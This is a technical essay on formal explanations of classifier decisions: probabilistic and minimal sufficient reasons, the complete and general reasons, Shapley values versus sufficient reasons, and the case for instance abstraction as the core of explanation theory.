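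Allowing a small chance of error can make a reason much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features and a threshold of 1,250 points. The first feature is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth one. For an instance with every feature, an ordinary sufficient reason needs the first feature and 250 others. But if the others are decided by coin tosses, about 500 of them will be present, and the chance of getting fewer than 250 is less than one in a million. The first feature alone is therefore a 0.999999-sufficient reason.

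### Why a reason can get worse when we add to it

The deletion procedure went wrong earlier because holding Greg's low GPA fixed excludes all the applicants who would have been admitted through a high GPA. In general, fixing another characteristic narrows the group we average over, and the average may be lower in the smaller group.

A set can therefore be impossible to shorten one step at a time and still be far from minimal. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an extreme case. Their tree has three yes/no features and answers "yes" unless exactly two of them are true. For the instance in which all three are true, the probabilities of a "yes" are:

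| Characteristics fixed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Any one | 1/2 |
| Any two | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 |

At $\delta=5/8$, the full instance qualifies, but dropping any one or two of its characteristics lowers the probability below the threshold. The deletion procedure therefore stops immediately and returns the whole instance, even though the only minimal reason is the empty set.

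The problem disappears when every feature pushes the decision in a fixed direction, as in the admissions rule. Dropping the characteristics that count against the decision never lowers the probability, so we can drop them first. Adding any of the remaining characteristics never lowers it either, so deletion works again. For Greg at 80%, we drop the low GPA first, then his work experience and earlier application, and end with "E". Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a minimal reason is tractable for all such decision trees.

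Another option is to limit the *number* of exceptions instead of their share. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) study both this version and the usual one in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*. Fixing another characteristic can remove exceptions but never create them, so the deletion procedure finds a minimal reason. For example, "E" has one exception among eight applicants, and "E and not-G" has the same exception among four.

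In practice, deletion may rarely fail to find a minimal set. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) requires only that no single feature can be dropped from the set, and cites earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations were truly minimal.

### How hard probabilistic reasons are to find

Arenas and colleagues proved the hardness result mentioned earlier for minimal probabilistic reasons in decision trees. They also proved that finding a shortest probabilistic reason is hard for every fixed $\delta$ above 0. The later journal version of *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* adds hardness results for approximation.

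Linear models are more manageable, but computing the exact probability for a given set of characteristics is still as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Sampling gives a good estimate, but an estimate can't settle whether a set qualifies if its true probability is almost exactly $\delta$. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid such near-ties by choosing a threshold at random between $\delta-\varepsilon$ and $\delta+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small tolerance on the probability. They then add characteristics in order of how much each helps the decision, and stop when the estimate reaches the threshold.

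With high probability, the result is a shortest reason for some threshold within $\varepsilon$ of the one requested. For example, a customer who asks for 95% certainty might get 94.9%, a difference that is unlikely to matter to them. For a given tolerance and chance of failure, the running time is roughly proportional to the number of features. The proof assumes that the features are independent and equally likely to take either value, which is a strong assumption for data about loan applicants.

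Two AAAI 2026 papers continue this work, but neither reports experiments. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a shortest probabilistic reason for a decision tree is feasible if the tree has few "yes" leaves or few "no" leaves, regardless of its total size. They prove similar results for short lists of rules. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, observes that work on global probabilistic reasons has been purely theoretical and plans to test these reasons, with applications to large data sets scheduled for 2026 and 2027.

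### Which distribution

A probabilistic reason depends on the population of applicants as well as on the classifier. If 60% of the people who pass the exam were first-time applicants with no other strengths, "E" would give Greg only a 40% chance of admission, even though the classifier would be the same.

The uniform distribution is convenient for proofs, but it revives the original objection because it makes pregnant men as common as pregnant women. Treating features as independent still allows pregnant men, even if each feature has a realistic frequency. Bassan and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to approximate the true distribution accurately, and that a fixed data set is a common substitute. Shapley values also average over completions and involve the same choice of distribution.

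A data set reflects the dependencies between features, but it has gaps. If Greg is the only person in it with a particular pair of characteristics, the pair appears to lead to his decision with 100% probability, even if the classifier would decide differently for others who share it. Sparse data makes explanations look shorter and more certain than they should. A large, recent data set is probably the best choice for an applicant who wants to know how people like her fare, but a full guarantee is better for an auditor looking for rare failures.

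### No single weakest condition

No one appears to have defined a complete reason for the probabilistic version, and Greg's case shows that there may be none. Suppose we want the weakest condition, built from his characteristics with "and" and "or", that gives at least an 80% chance of admission. "E" qualifies, with seven admissions among eight applicants. So does this condition:

$$\big(E\wedge(\neg F\vee W)\big)\vee(\neg F\wedge\neg G\wedge W).$$

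An applicant satisfies this condition by meeting Greg's complete reason or by matching him on everything except the exam. Seven applicants do, and the classifier admits six of them (about 86%). A single weakest condition would have to cover all nine applicants who satisfy either of these two conditions, and the classifier admits seven of those (about 78%). It admits no one else, so covering more applicants would only add rejections.

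The complete reason exists because joining two guarantees with "or" gives another guarantee. But joining two conditions that each reach 80% may give one that falls below 80%, because the two can share most of their admissions and have different exceptions.

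## Sufficient reasons compared with importance scores and heuristic rules

The most widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, do not need a class formula. They run the classifier on altered versions of the instance and use its outputs to compute a numerical importance score for each feature. Anchors, another popular tool, also treats the classifier as a black box but produces a rule, so its output is the closest of the three to a sufficient reason.

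### How the tools work

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the one being explained. The model's coefficients are the importance scores. They describe the classifier only as well as the linear model approximates it, and LIME doesn't guarantee a close approximation.

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes Anchors as a greedy search that adds characteristics of the instance until the decision holds for a chosen share of sampled inputs, such as 95%. If Anchors sampled all sixteen college applicants equally often, it would start with Greg's exam pass, which alone gives an 87.5% chance of admission. It would then add either his earlier application or his work experience, which brings the chance to 100%, and stop. With a threshold of 85%, it would stop after the exam pass.

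An anchor is therefore an estimate of a probabilistic sufficient reason. The tool's own definition, quoted in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), sounds stronger because it describes an anchor as a rule that fixes the prediction "locally", so that changes to the other features "do not matter". An early version, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), aimed for about 95% precision. In simulations on two data sets, it was more precise than LIME's linear models at every level of coverage.

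SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features. Suppose we know nothing about an applicant and learn her characteristics one at a time. Each new fact changes the average output over the applicants who fit what we know. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes, taken over every order in which we could learn the facts:

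$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $v(S)$ is the average output when we know the characteristics in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those characteristics come before $i$. Shapley values have their own guarantee, called *local accuracy*. As *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) explains, the values and the starting average add up to the model's output. This guarantee doesn't identify a set of features that would keep the decision the same.

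### Heuristic rules checked against exact reasons

The solver test for sufficiency works on any set of characteristics, including one produced by a heuristic tool. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used it to check explanations of boosted trees for five data sets. They called an explanation "optimistic" if it was too small to guarantee the decision and "pessimistic" if it was larger than necessary. Because LIME scores every feature, they limited its explanations to the number of features in a known sufficient reason.

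| Data set | LIME: too small | LIME: too large | LIME: exact | Anchors: too small | Anchors: too large | Anchors: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
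| german (credit) | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The lending data is the exception, probably because its exact reasons average only 1.4 features. On the german data, anchors averaged 2.2 features, while the sufficient reasons that replaced them averaged 9.0. Even the shortest possible sufficient reasons averaged 6.3, so much of the anchors' brevity came from leaving out facts needed for the guarantee.

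Some insufficient sets are not part of any sufficient reason, so "too small" can be a misleading name for these failures. Darwiche and Hirth describe an optimistic explanation as part of a sufficient reason, but Greg's exam pass and low GPA together don't guarantee admission, and no sufficient reason for his admission contains both.

Some of the counterexamples to Anchors' explanations were real inputs. This matters because Anchors doesn't guarantee that its explanations hold for every input, so it may seem unfair to fail it on inputs that nobody will meet. For a small model that classifies animals, Anchors explained the classification of a pit viper as a reptile by its having no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The toad in the same data set also has none of these, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation is that the animal has a backbone and a tail, and has no feathers,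 milk, fins or legs.

Yu and colleagues measured how much unrealistic inputs matter when they tested the tools in 2022 on 62 data sets, with and without the constraints they had learned from the data. To turn the scores from LIME and SHAP into sets, they kept the features that pushed towards the decision. Depending on the type of model, the share of correct explanations changed as follows:

| Tool | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
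|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6–38% | 31–61% |
| Anchors | 7–24% | 70–74% |
| SHAP | 49–73% | 92–95% |

Many of the failures of Anchors therefore depended on combinations of values that the constraints rule out. SHAP's high rates are partly due to the size of its explanations. For Greg, its method would keep the exam, the earlier application and the work experience, which together are sufficient but include one more feature than he needs. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from all three tools were larger than necessary, often much larger.

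For decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) compared anchors with probabilistic sufficient reasons, which allow for exceptions, and found the anchors less precise and less concise. It also criticises the anchors for including features that are not on the instance's path through the tree. That is weaker evidence of error, since one of Greg's sufficient reasons includes his work experience, which is not on his path.

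Newer tests on neural networks gave similar results. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues found that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and from SIS, another sampling method, were sufficient. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) reports that, on every benchmark, fewer than 20% of anchors were sufficient. Anchors often failed to produce any explanation within ten minutes, and the paper estimates that only about one data point in 24 received a sufficient explanation in time. Users who need a guarantee should check a heuristic rule before relying on it. If a rule that usually holds is enough, the relevant evidence is its precision on the cases the user expects to meet.

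### Greg's Shapley values

Let the output be 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, and let all sixteen applicants be equally likely. The average output is then 7/16. Greg's Shapley values are 91/192 for the exam pass, 11/192 each for the earlier application and the work experience, and −5/192 for the low GPA. They add up to 9/16, the difference between his output of 1 and the average.

The GPA gets a score although it appears in no sufficient reason. If we learn it first, it lowers the chance of admission from 7/16 to 6/16. If we learn it second, just after the exam pass, it lowers the chance from 7/8 to 3/4. In every other order we already know about the earlier application or the work experience, and the GPA changes nothing. It comes first in a quarter of the orders and directly after an opening exam pass in a twelfth, so its score is

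$$\tfrac14\left(-\tfrac1{16}\right)+\tfrac1{12}\left(-\tfrac18\right)=-\tfrac{5}{192}.$$

### The argument that such scores mislead

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature *relevant* to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Because sufficient and necessary reasons determine each other, an irrelevant feature appears in no necessary reason either. Adversarial examples are altered inputs that change a model's decision. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) likewise concludes that adversarial examples that alter no more features than they must never alter an irrelevant one.

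Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values mislead because they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. This happens under the college's rule for a first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither a high GPA nor work experience. The classifier rejects her, and the only sufficient reason is (F, not-G, not-W). The exam pass is irrelevant because she would be rejected with or without it. Yet ranking the features by the absolute value of their scores puts the exam first, since its Shapley value is 17/64 and each of the other three characteristics gets −15/64.

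In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, an even simpler classifier gives the decisive feature a score of zero. It has two yes/no features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4. If the first feature is true, the class is 3. Otherwise the class is 4 if the second feature is true and 0 if it is false. For an instance with both features true, only the first matters, and the calculation goes like this:

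| Order | Average at the start | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature, then second | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second feature, then first | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The first feature raises the average by 0.5 in one order and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, so its score is 0. The irrelevant second feature scores 0.5.

### What the scores measure instead

The obvious reply is that a Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the expected output while other facts were still unknown, not whether the feature helped to guarantee the decision. Greg's low GPA did count against him in that sense, so its negative sign is correct. The rejected applicant's exam pass counted in her favour but was not enough. Her sufficient reason doesn't mention the pass, but she has good reason to want to know that it counted, because she will still need it to get in if she gains work experience next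 year.

The disagreement is partly about what "misleading" means. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call scores misleading if they are non-zero for an irrelevant feature or zero for a relevant one. By that definition, any score that counts Greg's GPA as a disadvantage is misleading, even when the reader understands exactly what the score means.

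The reply is weaker against the two-feature classifier. Part of the trouble is that the calculation averages class numbers, which may be mere labels. If we set the output to 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the decisive feature scores 1/2 and the irrelevant one scores 0. But Létoffé and colleagues construct models whose outputs are real quantities, including continuous ones, in which the only relevant feature scores 0. The arithmetic is right, since the feature's effects cancel out, but a user who takes the zero to mean that the feature made no contribution, as is usual, will be wrong about the model.

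Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence of SHAP, based on its use in important discoveries and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Successful applications are some evidence that the scores help show which inputs a model responds to, but not that they identify the facts that determined a particular decision.

### Scores built from sufficient reasons

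Huang and Marques-Silva no longer reject Shapley values altogether. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the choice of $v(S)$ and propose a new one, which is 1 if the characteristics in $S$ guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. Measures of voting power, which date from the 1950s, are similar in that a coalition of voters either wins or loses. In each order, all the credit goes to the characteristic that completes a guarantee. For Greg, the exam pass gets the credit unless it comes before both the earlier application and the work experience, so its score is 2/3.

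*Formal feature attribution* is simpler still. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, define it as the share of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain the feature. Greg's scores under the three definitions are as follows:

| Characteristic | Usual Shapley value | Redefined Shapley value | Formal feature attribution |
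|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 91/192 (0.474) | 2/3 | 1 |
| Applied before | 11/192 (0.057) | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Work experience | 11/192 (0.057) | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Low GPA | −5/192 (−0.026) | 0 | 0 |

Both newer scores give zero to exactly the irrelevant features, but they can disagree about the rest. For the applicant with two sufficient reasons for rejection, (not-E) and (F, not-G, not-W), formal feature attribution gives all four characteristics 1/2, because each appears in one of the two reasons. The redefined Shapley value gives 3/4 to the failed exam, which is enough for rejection by itself, and 1/12 to each of the others. Cuartas Granada and colleagues call formal feature attribution unbiased, but counting every reason equally is a choice, and here it hides a large difference between the exam and the other characteristics.

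Giving each feature a single score also loses information about which combinations of features guarantee the decision. Every feature has an attribution of 1/2 whether the decision's reasons are (a, b) and (c, d) or (a, c) and (b, d), although a and b together guarantee the decision only in the first case. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) argues more generally that importance scores aren't by themselves hypotheses about how the model behaves. A sufficient reason is such a hypothesis, and a single counterexample can refute it.

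Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the redefined score. They measured how closely the two tools agreed on the five most important features, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list. Across eleven data sets, average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools. This overstates the result, since agreement was high for iris and reached 0.70 on a second data set. However, iris has only four features, which leaves little room for the tools to disagree. On the other nine data sets, average agreement was 0.53 or less.

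nuSHAP tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs, because exact tests are too slow for complex models. A score of zero from nuSHAP therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant. On the digit images it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP.

### Reasons for an output and causes in the world

Importance scores, like sufficient reasons, explain only the classifier's output. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* points out that such an explanation can be valid for the model but misleading about the real world, because the model may be wrong.

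The same caution applies to necessary reasons, which assume that nothing else changes. An applicant who takes a job to gain work experience may see her grades fall as a result. A causal model can represent this effect because it specifies how changing one variable affects the others. The class formula specifies only how the features determine the decision.

Research on *actual causality*, the study of what caused a particular event, defines explanations within causal models. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this approach to crashes, describing a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of obstacles that still makes the system crash when the other obstacles are removed. A crash may have more than one such explanation, just as a decision may have more than one sufficient reason.

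A sufficient reason guarantees the outcome whatever else is in the scene, whereas the causal definition compares a failure with only one simpler scene. Suppose a vehicle hits a parked van and would still hit it on an otherwise empty road. Under the causal definition, the van alone explains the crash. But the van is not a sufficient reason if a barrier in front of it would have made the vehicle stop. The causal explanation is therefore shorter but less general. The paper suggests keeping the obstacles that explain the crash and varying the rest to generate more failures for engineers to study. They would have to test each new scene, because only a sufficient reason would guarantee the failure in advance.

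Outcomes with a backup are difficult for both causal definitions and sufficient reasons. Removing only Greg's earlier application or only his work experience would not change the decision, so a simple test of what made the difference would count neither. With sufficient reasons, both count, because each appears in a different reason. Some definitions of actual causation give a similar result by testing the earlier application in a version of the case where the work experience is missing.

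### Which reason to show

A decision can have hundreds of sufficient reasons, as in the compiled forest for the ionosphere data. The usual choice is a shortest one. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) describes using solvers to find the smallest reasons that hold on a sample of the model's behaviour. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give an example where the shortest reason is less obvious than a longer one. A simple machine accepts the word "bbbbb". Tracing its steps suggests that the first two letters are the reason. They are sufficient, but so is the third letter alone for five-letter words.

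Sufficient reasons can tie in length, as Greg's two do with two characteristics each. They also tie in coverage, since each covers four of the sixteen possible applicants. A college could break the tie by counting how many real applicants each reason covers, or by preferring facts that Greg can document. It could also show him the complete reason, which in his case is short enough to read.

The choice of which reason to show matters more when the parties have different interests. Under the rule that also rewards a rich hometown, Susan's admission has two reasons, (E, G) and (E, R). A college that always shows the reason without the hometown will tell her nothing false but will hide the evidence that its classifier is biased. Fixing a selection rule before any decision would at least prevent the college from choosing reasons case by case.

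Marques-Silva describes how solvers can determine directly whether a given feature is relevant, so an auditor may not need to see a list. For random forests, this is far faster than the most straightforward encoding of the question. If a protected feature is relevant, that is enough to prove that the classifier is biased.

A good default is to show the person affected the complete reason when it is short. When it is long, the explanation could start with the characteristics that appear in every sufficient reason, then give one sufficient reason and state clearly that others exist. Without that statement, someone who sees only (E, W) may conclude that Greg needed his work experience.

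### Evidence from people

Experiments would be needed to show whether people draw that conclusion. The tests described above measured sufficiency, length, agreement and running time, not what people understood or did. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and write that shorter reasons are "presumably easier to interpret by humans". Marques-Silva argues for smaller explanations by appealing to known limits on human cognition. *Nothing Else Matters* used simulated users, and acknowledges that only experiments with people could show how widely they would apply one of LIME's linear explanations.

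There is therefore no evidence here from controlled studies that people use sufficient reasons well, or better than importance scores. A useful trial could explain the same decision to three groups, giving one group a single sufficient reason, another the complete reason and the third the Shapley values, and then ask them to predict the classifier's decisions on other applicants. These should include applicants like Susan, who was admitted without satisfying Greg's complete reason, because participants who mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one will predict that she was rejected.

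## The argument that instance abstraction is the core, premise by premise

Darwiche ends his tutorial with what he calls a firm belief: a "comprehensive and well-founded" theory of explanation has to be built around instance abstraction. He gives no formal argument for it, but most of the steps of one appear in the tutorial and in his papers with Hirth and Ji:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
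| 1. What we need to explain is a fact about which inputs the classifier puts in which class. | Darwiche, who writes that class formulas are "all we need to explain decisions" |
| 2. A reason is a condition that the instance meets and that guarantees the decision. | Darwiche |
| 3. The weakest such condition is best, because it drops whatever did not matter. | Darwiche asks for the weakest condition; the "because" is a reconstruction |
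| 4. The condition's vocabulary must come from the instance. | Darwiche offers two such vocabularies; the general rule is a reconstruction |
| 5. Within such a vocabulary, there is only one weakest condition. | Darwiche and Hirth, for the complete reason |
| 6. The other kinds of explanation follow from it by standard operations. | Theorems of Darwiche and Hirth, Darwiche and Ji, and Ji and Darwiche |

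The conclusion is that a theory of explanation should start from this condition. Darwiche adds that this simplifies the theory, clarifies its notions and helps with computation. The inference from the six steps to the conclusion is a reconstruction.

This order of definition is newer than most of the results. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth defined the complete reason from the sufficient reasons. In 2023, Ji and Darwiche defined the general reason with the selection operator and then proved that it is the weakest condition of its kind. Darwiche's tutorial turns that theorem into the definition, and he says in a footnote that he reversed the formulation "to serve the storyline". He says in other footnotes that general sufficient and general necessary reasons were originally defined without mentioning the general reason. So the theorems don't require starting from instance abstraction. If it is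 the core, that must be because it organises the subject better than the alternatives.

### Two models with the same function

Suppose two lenders' models both decline everyone from the same three postcodes and accept everyone else. One model estimates flood risk from the postcode and declines people whose homes are likely to flood. The other estimates ethnicity from the postcode and declines people who probably belong to a minority. The models make the same decision on every possible applicant, so they have the same class formulas and the same complete, general, sufficient and necessary reasons. These reasons therefore can't show which lender's model used ethnicity, which a court would want to know.

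A defender of the theory can answer that the applicant asked about a decision, and that the function alone determines what would have changed it. This is right for many questions, such as whether Greg would have been admitted without his work experience. But if the town builds a flood barrier and both lenders retrain their models, the first may start lending there while the second keeps declining applications, and someone who knew only the function could not have predicted that difference.

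Liu and Lorini (2021) acknowledge this restriction in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*. They describe a classifier as a very simple causal system with only two layers, the inputs and the output. They point out that several old disputes about causal explanation then disappear, such as whether an explanation must describe the chain of events that led to the outcome. But they note that Bayesian networks and neural networks do have variables between the inputs and the output. For those models, the disputes disappear only because the two-layer description leaves out what was in dispute.

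The theory can recover part of the mechanism if we apply it in stages. We first treat the second lender's ethnicity estimate as an output and ask for its complete reason, which is the postcode. We then treat the estimate as an input and ask for the reason for the decline, which is the estimate. The definitions work at both stages. However, someone first has to find the internal quantity and work out what it represents, which is most of the difficulty for a neural network. A *comprehensive* theory of explanation would have to cover that step too.

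### The facts and the rule

Requiring a guarantee has good precedents in philosophy. Liu and Lorini trace the idea to the deductive-nomological model, on which we explain a fact by deducing it from other facts and laws. Greg's admission can be deduced in this way from his complete reason, which supplies the facts, and the class formula, which serves as the law. An applicant who sees only the complete reason has the facts without the law, and has to trust that the decision follows from them.

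Liu and Lorini also draw on the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, who hold that a causal explanation should cite a relationship that stays stable when we intervene on the variables it mentions. Liu and Lorini argue that explanations of classifiers use this idea but apply it to the decision, so that a set of facts explains the decision if the decision stays the same however the other facts change.

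Neither account requires the explaining condition to be as weak as possible. That requirement needs its own defence, and it achieves nothing for some decisions.

### When the weakest condition drops nothing

A *parity* classifier with three yes/no features, X, Y and Z, answers "yes" when an odd number of them are true. If all three are true, the answer is "yes", but changing any one of them gives a "no", so the only sufficient reason is the whole instance. The complete reason is therefore also the whole instance, and so is the general reason, because the two coincide when every feature has two values.

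The result is faithful, since every feature did matter. But it adds nothing to the description of the instance except the news that nothing in it can go. It also fails to distinguish parity from a very different classifier that answers "yes" only when all three features are true:

| For the instance with X, Y and Z all true | "An odd number are true" | "All three are true" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reason | X and Y and Z | X and Y and Z |
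| Necessary reasons | X; Y; Z | X; Y; Z |
| Instances that get a "yes" | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Answer if both X and Y change | yes | no |
| Chance of a "yes" if we fix only X | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Usual Shapley value of each feature | 1/6 | 7/24 |

The last two rows treat all eight instances as equally likely. The best short explanation of the first classifier's answer is "an odd number are true", which is its class formula in words. Darwiche set this answer aside as trivial.

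Darwiche encounters a mild form of the problem in the example of the 42-year-old, whose complete reason just restated the age and BMI intervals. He writes that "no abstraction took place" and switches to the general reason, which solves the problem in that case. There is no such alternative for parity on yes/no features.

Parity is an extreme case, but most functions are closer to it than to the admissions rule. Suppose we build a classifier with 20 yes/no features by tossing a coin for each of its roughly one million instances. For a set of characteristics that leaves five features free to be sufficient, all 32 instances that share those characteristics must get the same answer. One of these is the instance we are explaining, so the other 31 tosses must all match it, which has probability $2^{-31}$. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five free features, so the chance that any of them works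 is below 1 in 100,000. For almost every decision of such a classifier, each sufficient reason would therefore need at least 16 of the 20 characteristics.

Trained classifiers can be very different, like the network that needed only three of 256 pixels to recognise a 0. The case for the weakest condition therefore rests partly on the fact that many decisions by the classifiers people actually build depend on only a small part of the input. Logic does not guarantee this, so researchers have to check it for each kind of model.

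### When the weakest condition is too long to read

A weakest condition can also leave out much of the instance and still be useless to a reader. Suppose a classifier has 20 yes/no features and answers "yes" when at least ten are true. For an instance with all 20 true, any ten characteristics form a sufficient reason, so the complete reason has to cover 184,756 sufficient reasons. A circuit can do this compactly, since sorting networks can count the true features efficiently, but few people could read it. The English version, "at least ten of the twenty", is short only because English has number words, which the theory's formulas lack.

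Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, explain a class as a whole, using conditions that every member satisfies. They leave out "or" to avoid long formulas. With "or", they could describe the class exactly by listing its members, but they object that such an expression can be exponentially large and hard to understand. They accept conditions that also cover some non-members to keep them readable.

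Darwiche sees the difficulty too. He asks how we can use complete reasons that are "too complex to be interpretable by humans", and answers that we can derive sufficient and necessary reasons from them. The complete reason then only has to be the best condition to calculate with, rather than the best one to show an applicant. The weakest condition is much easier to defend as a basis for calculation, because a stronger one would lose some of the sufficient reasons.

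### Which vocabulary

The complete reason and the general reason are both instance abstractions. In their 2026 paper, Ji and Darwiche describe an instance abstraction as a necessary and sufficient condition that satisfies "some syntactic restriction", and Zhang and Darwiche reach the general reason by relaxing the restriction on literals. The term therefore covers a family of conditions, one for each vocabulary, and calling instance abstraction the core of the theory does not settle which of them we should use.

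We can also use other vocabularies. For example, the conditions of Calautti and colleagues can compare features with each other, as in "$v_1=v_2$" or "$v_1\neq v_2$". They use these conditions for whole classes, but we can also use them for one instance. The bank in the earlier example requires a valid passport and the same surname on the passport and the bank card. For a customer with her married name on both, the complete reason lists three facts, namely that the passport is valid, that it has her married name, and that the card does too. If we may compare features, the weakest condition is "the passport is valid and the names match", which is a better explanation. Calautti and colleagues also prove that checking their conditions is easy for linear classifiers and for decision diagrams.

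But "the passport is valid and the names match" is also the bank's whole rule. As we enrich the vocabulary, the weakest condition gets closer to the class formula, and if we allow every statement that is true of the instance, the two are the same. Darwiche therefore needs a reason to allow some of these statements but not all of them.

A property that Ji and Darwiche call *fixation* could supply one. A formula is fixated on an instance if we can write it with "and" and "or" using only literals that are true of the instance. Equivalently, anyone who satisfies the formula still satisfies it after we reset any of their features to the instance's values. The general reason is the largest fixated part of the class. Comparisons between features are not fixated. A customer with her maiden name on both documents satisfies "the names match", but if we reset only her passport to the instance's married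 name, the names no longer match.

Fixation is an attractive requirement because becoming more like Greg can never stop someone from satisfying Greg's reason. It also helps with computation. When the general reason is a set of clauses built from literals true of the instance, a program searching for general necessary reasons can discard clauses with unnecessary features as it runs, which Darwiche calls "particularly striking". But fixation also rules out the explanation the bank's customer would want. The choice of vocabulary depends on what the explanation is for, and the argument for instance abstraction doesn't settle that choice.

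### Uniqueness and continuous features

Once we have chosen a vocabulary, the claim that there is only one weakest condition is mostly right. It fails when the reasons are probabilistic, as Greg's case showed, but such reasons don't guarantee the decision. It can also fail, less obviously, when features have infinitely many values.

Consider again the model that predicts liquid water when $0<T_1+T_2<100$, with $T_1=-10$ and $T_2=20$. The selection test for the general reason keeps every input that still leads to "liquid" after we reset either temperature. These are the inputs with

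$$0<T_1+T_2<100,\qquad -20<T_1<80,\qquad 10<T_2<110.$$

This set is unique, but part of its boundary is a sloping line. A finite formula whose literals each restrict one feature can describe only a finite collection of boxes, and no such collection has exactly this boundary. So the general reason exists as a set of inputs, but no finite formula built from these literals expresses it. This problem arises for linear models and neural networks with continuous inputs, but not for decision trees and random forests, because they compare each feature with a few cut-offs. By contrast, if there are finitely many features, the complete reason is always a finite formula, because an instance then has finitely many characteristics.

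### What follows from the abstraction and what does not

The claim that other explanations follow from instance abstraction is the strongest part of the argument, and it is partly true:

| Kind of explanation or measure | What we need in order to derive it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary reasons | The complete reason |
| Robustness, shortest flips, bias in the decision | The complete reason |
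| Redefined Shapley values, formal feature attribution | The complete reason |
| General sufficient and general necessary reasons | The general reason |
| The broadest single explanation | The general reason and a measure of size |
| Contrastive explanations | The class formulas, to form a merged class |
| Bias in the classifier | The complete reason can reveal it but can seldom rule it out |
| Support of a conjunctive counterfactual | The complete reason for the altered instance |
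| Probabilistic reasons, usual Shapley values | The whole function and a distribution |
| Conditions that describe a whole class | The class formula |
| Path explanations | The structure of the tree |

The newer importance scores are on the list because they depend only on which sets of the instance's characteristics guarantee the decision, and the complete reason contains exactly that information. The probabilistic reasons and the usual Shapley values depend on more than this, so they cannot be computed from the complete reason. For example, the parity classifier and its stricter companion have the same complete reason for the instance with three true features, but they give different probabilities and different Shapley values.

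Similarly, Greg's complete reason yielded only two of the five types of counterfactual that Amgoud and Cooper identify. When the inputs are constrained, the complete reason alone also does not pick out the reasons preferred in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*.

Every entry in the table can be derived from the class formula, except those that need a distribution or the structure of a tree. Darwiche's theory already requires the class formula to compute the instance abstraction. Instance abstraction is therefore the core of the theory in the sense that most explanations of a single decision are derived through it, but it is not the theory's foundation.

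### Starting from sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva and his co-authors take minimal sufficient sets as basic and never mention an abstraction. They need only test whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the decision. The minimal sets that pass are the sufficient reasons. A set of features can flip the decision exactly when fixing all the other features fails the test, and the minimal sets that can flip it are the necessary reasons. Either list can be computed from the other by hitting-set duality. This answers two of Darwiche's three questions without an operator or a special formula.

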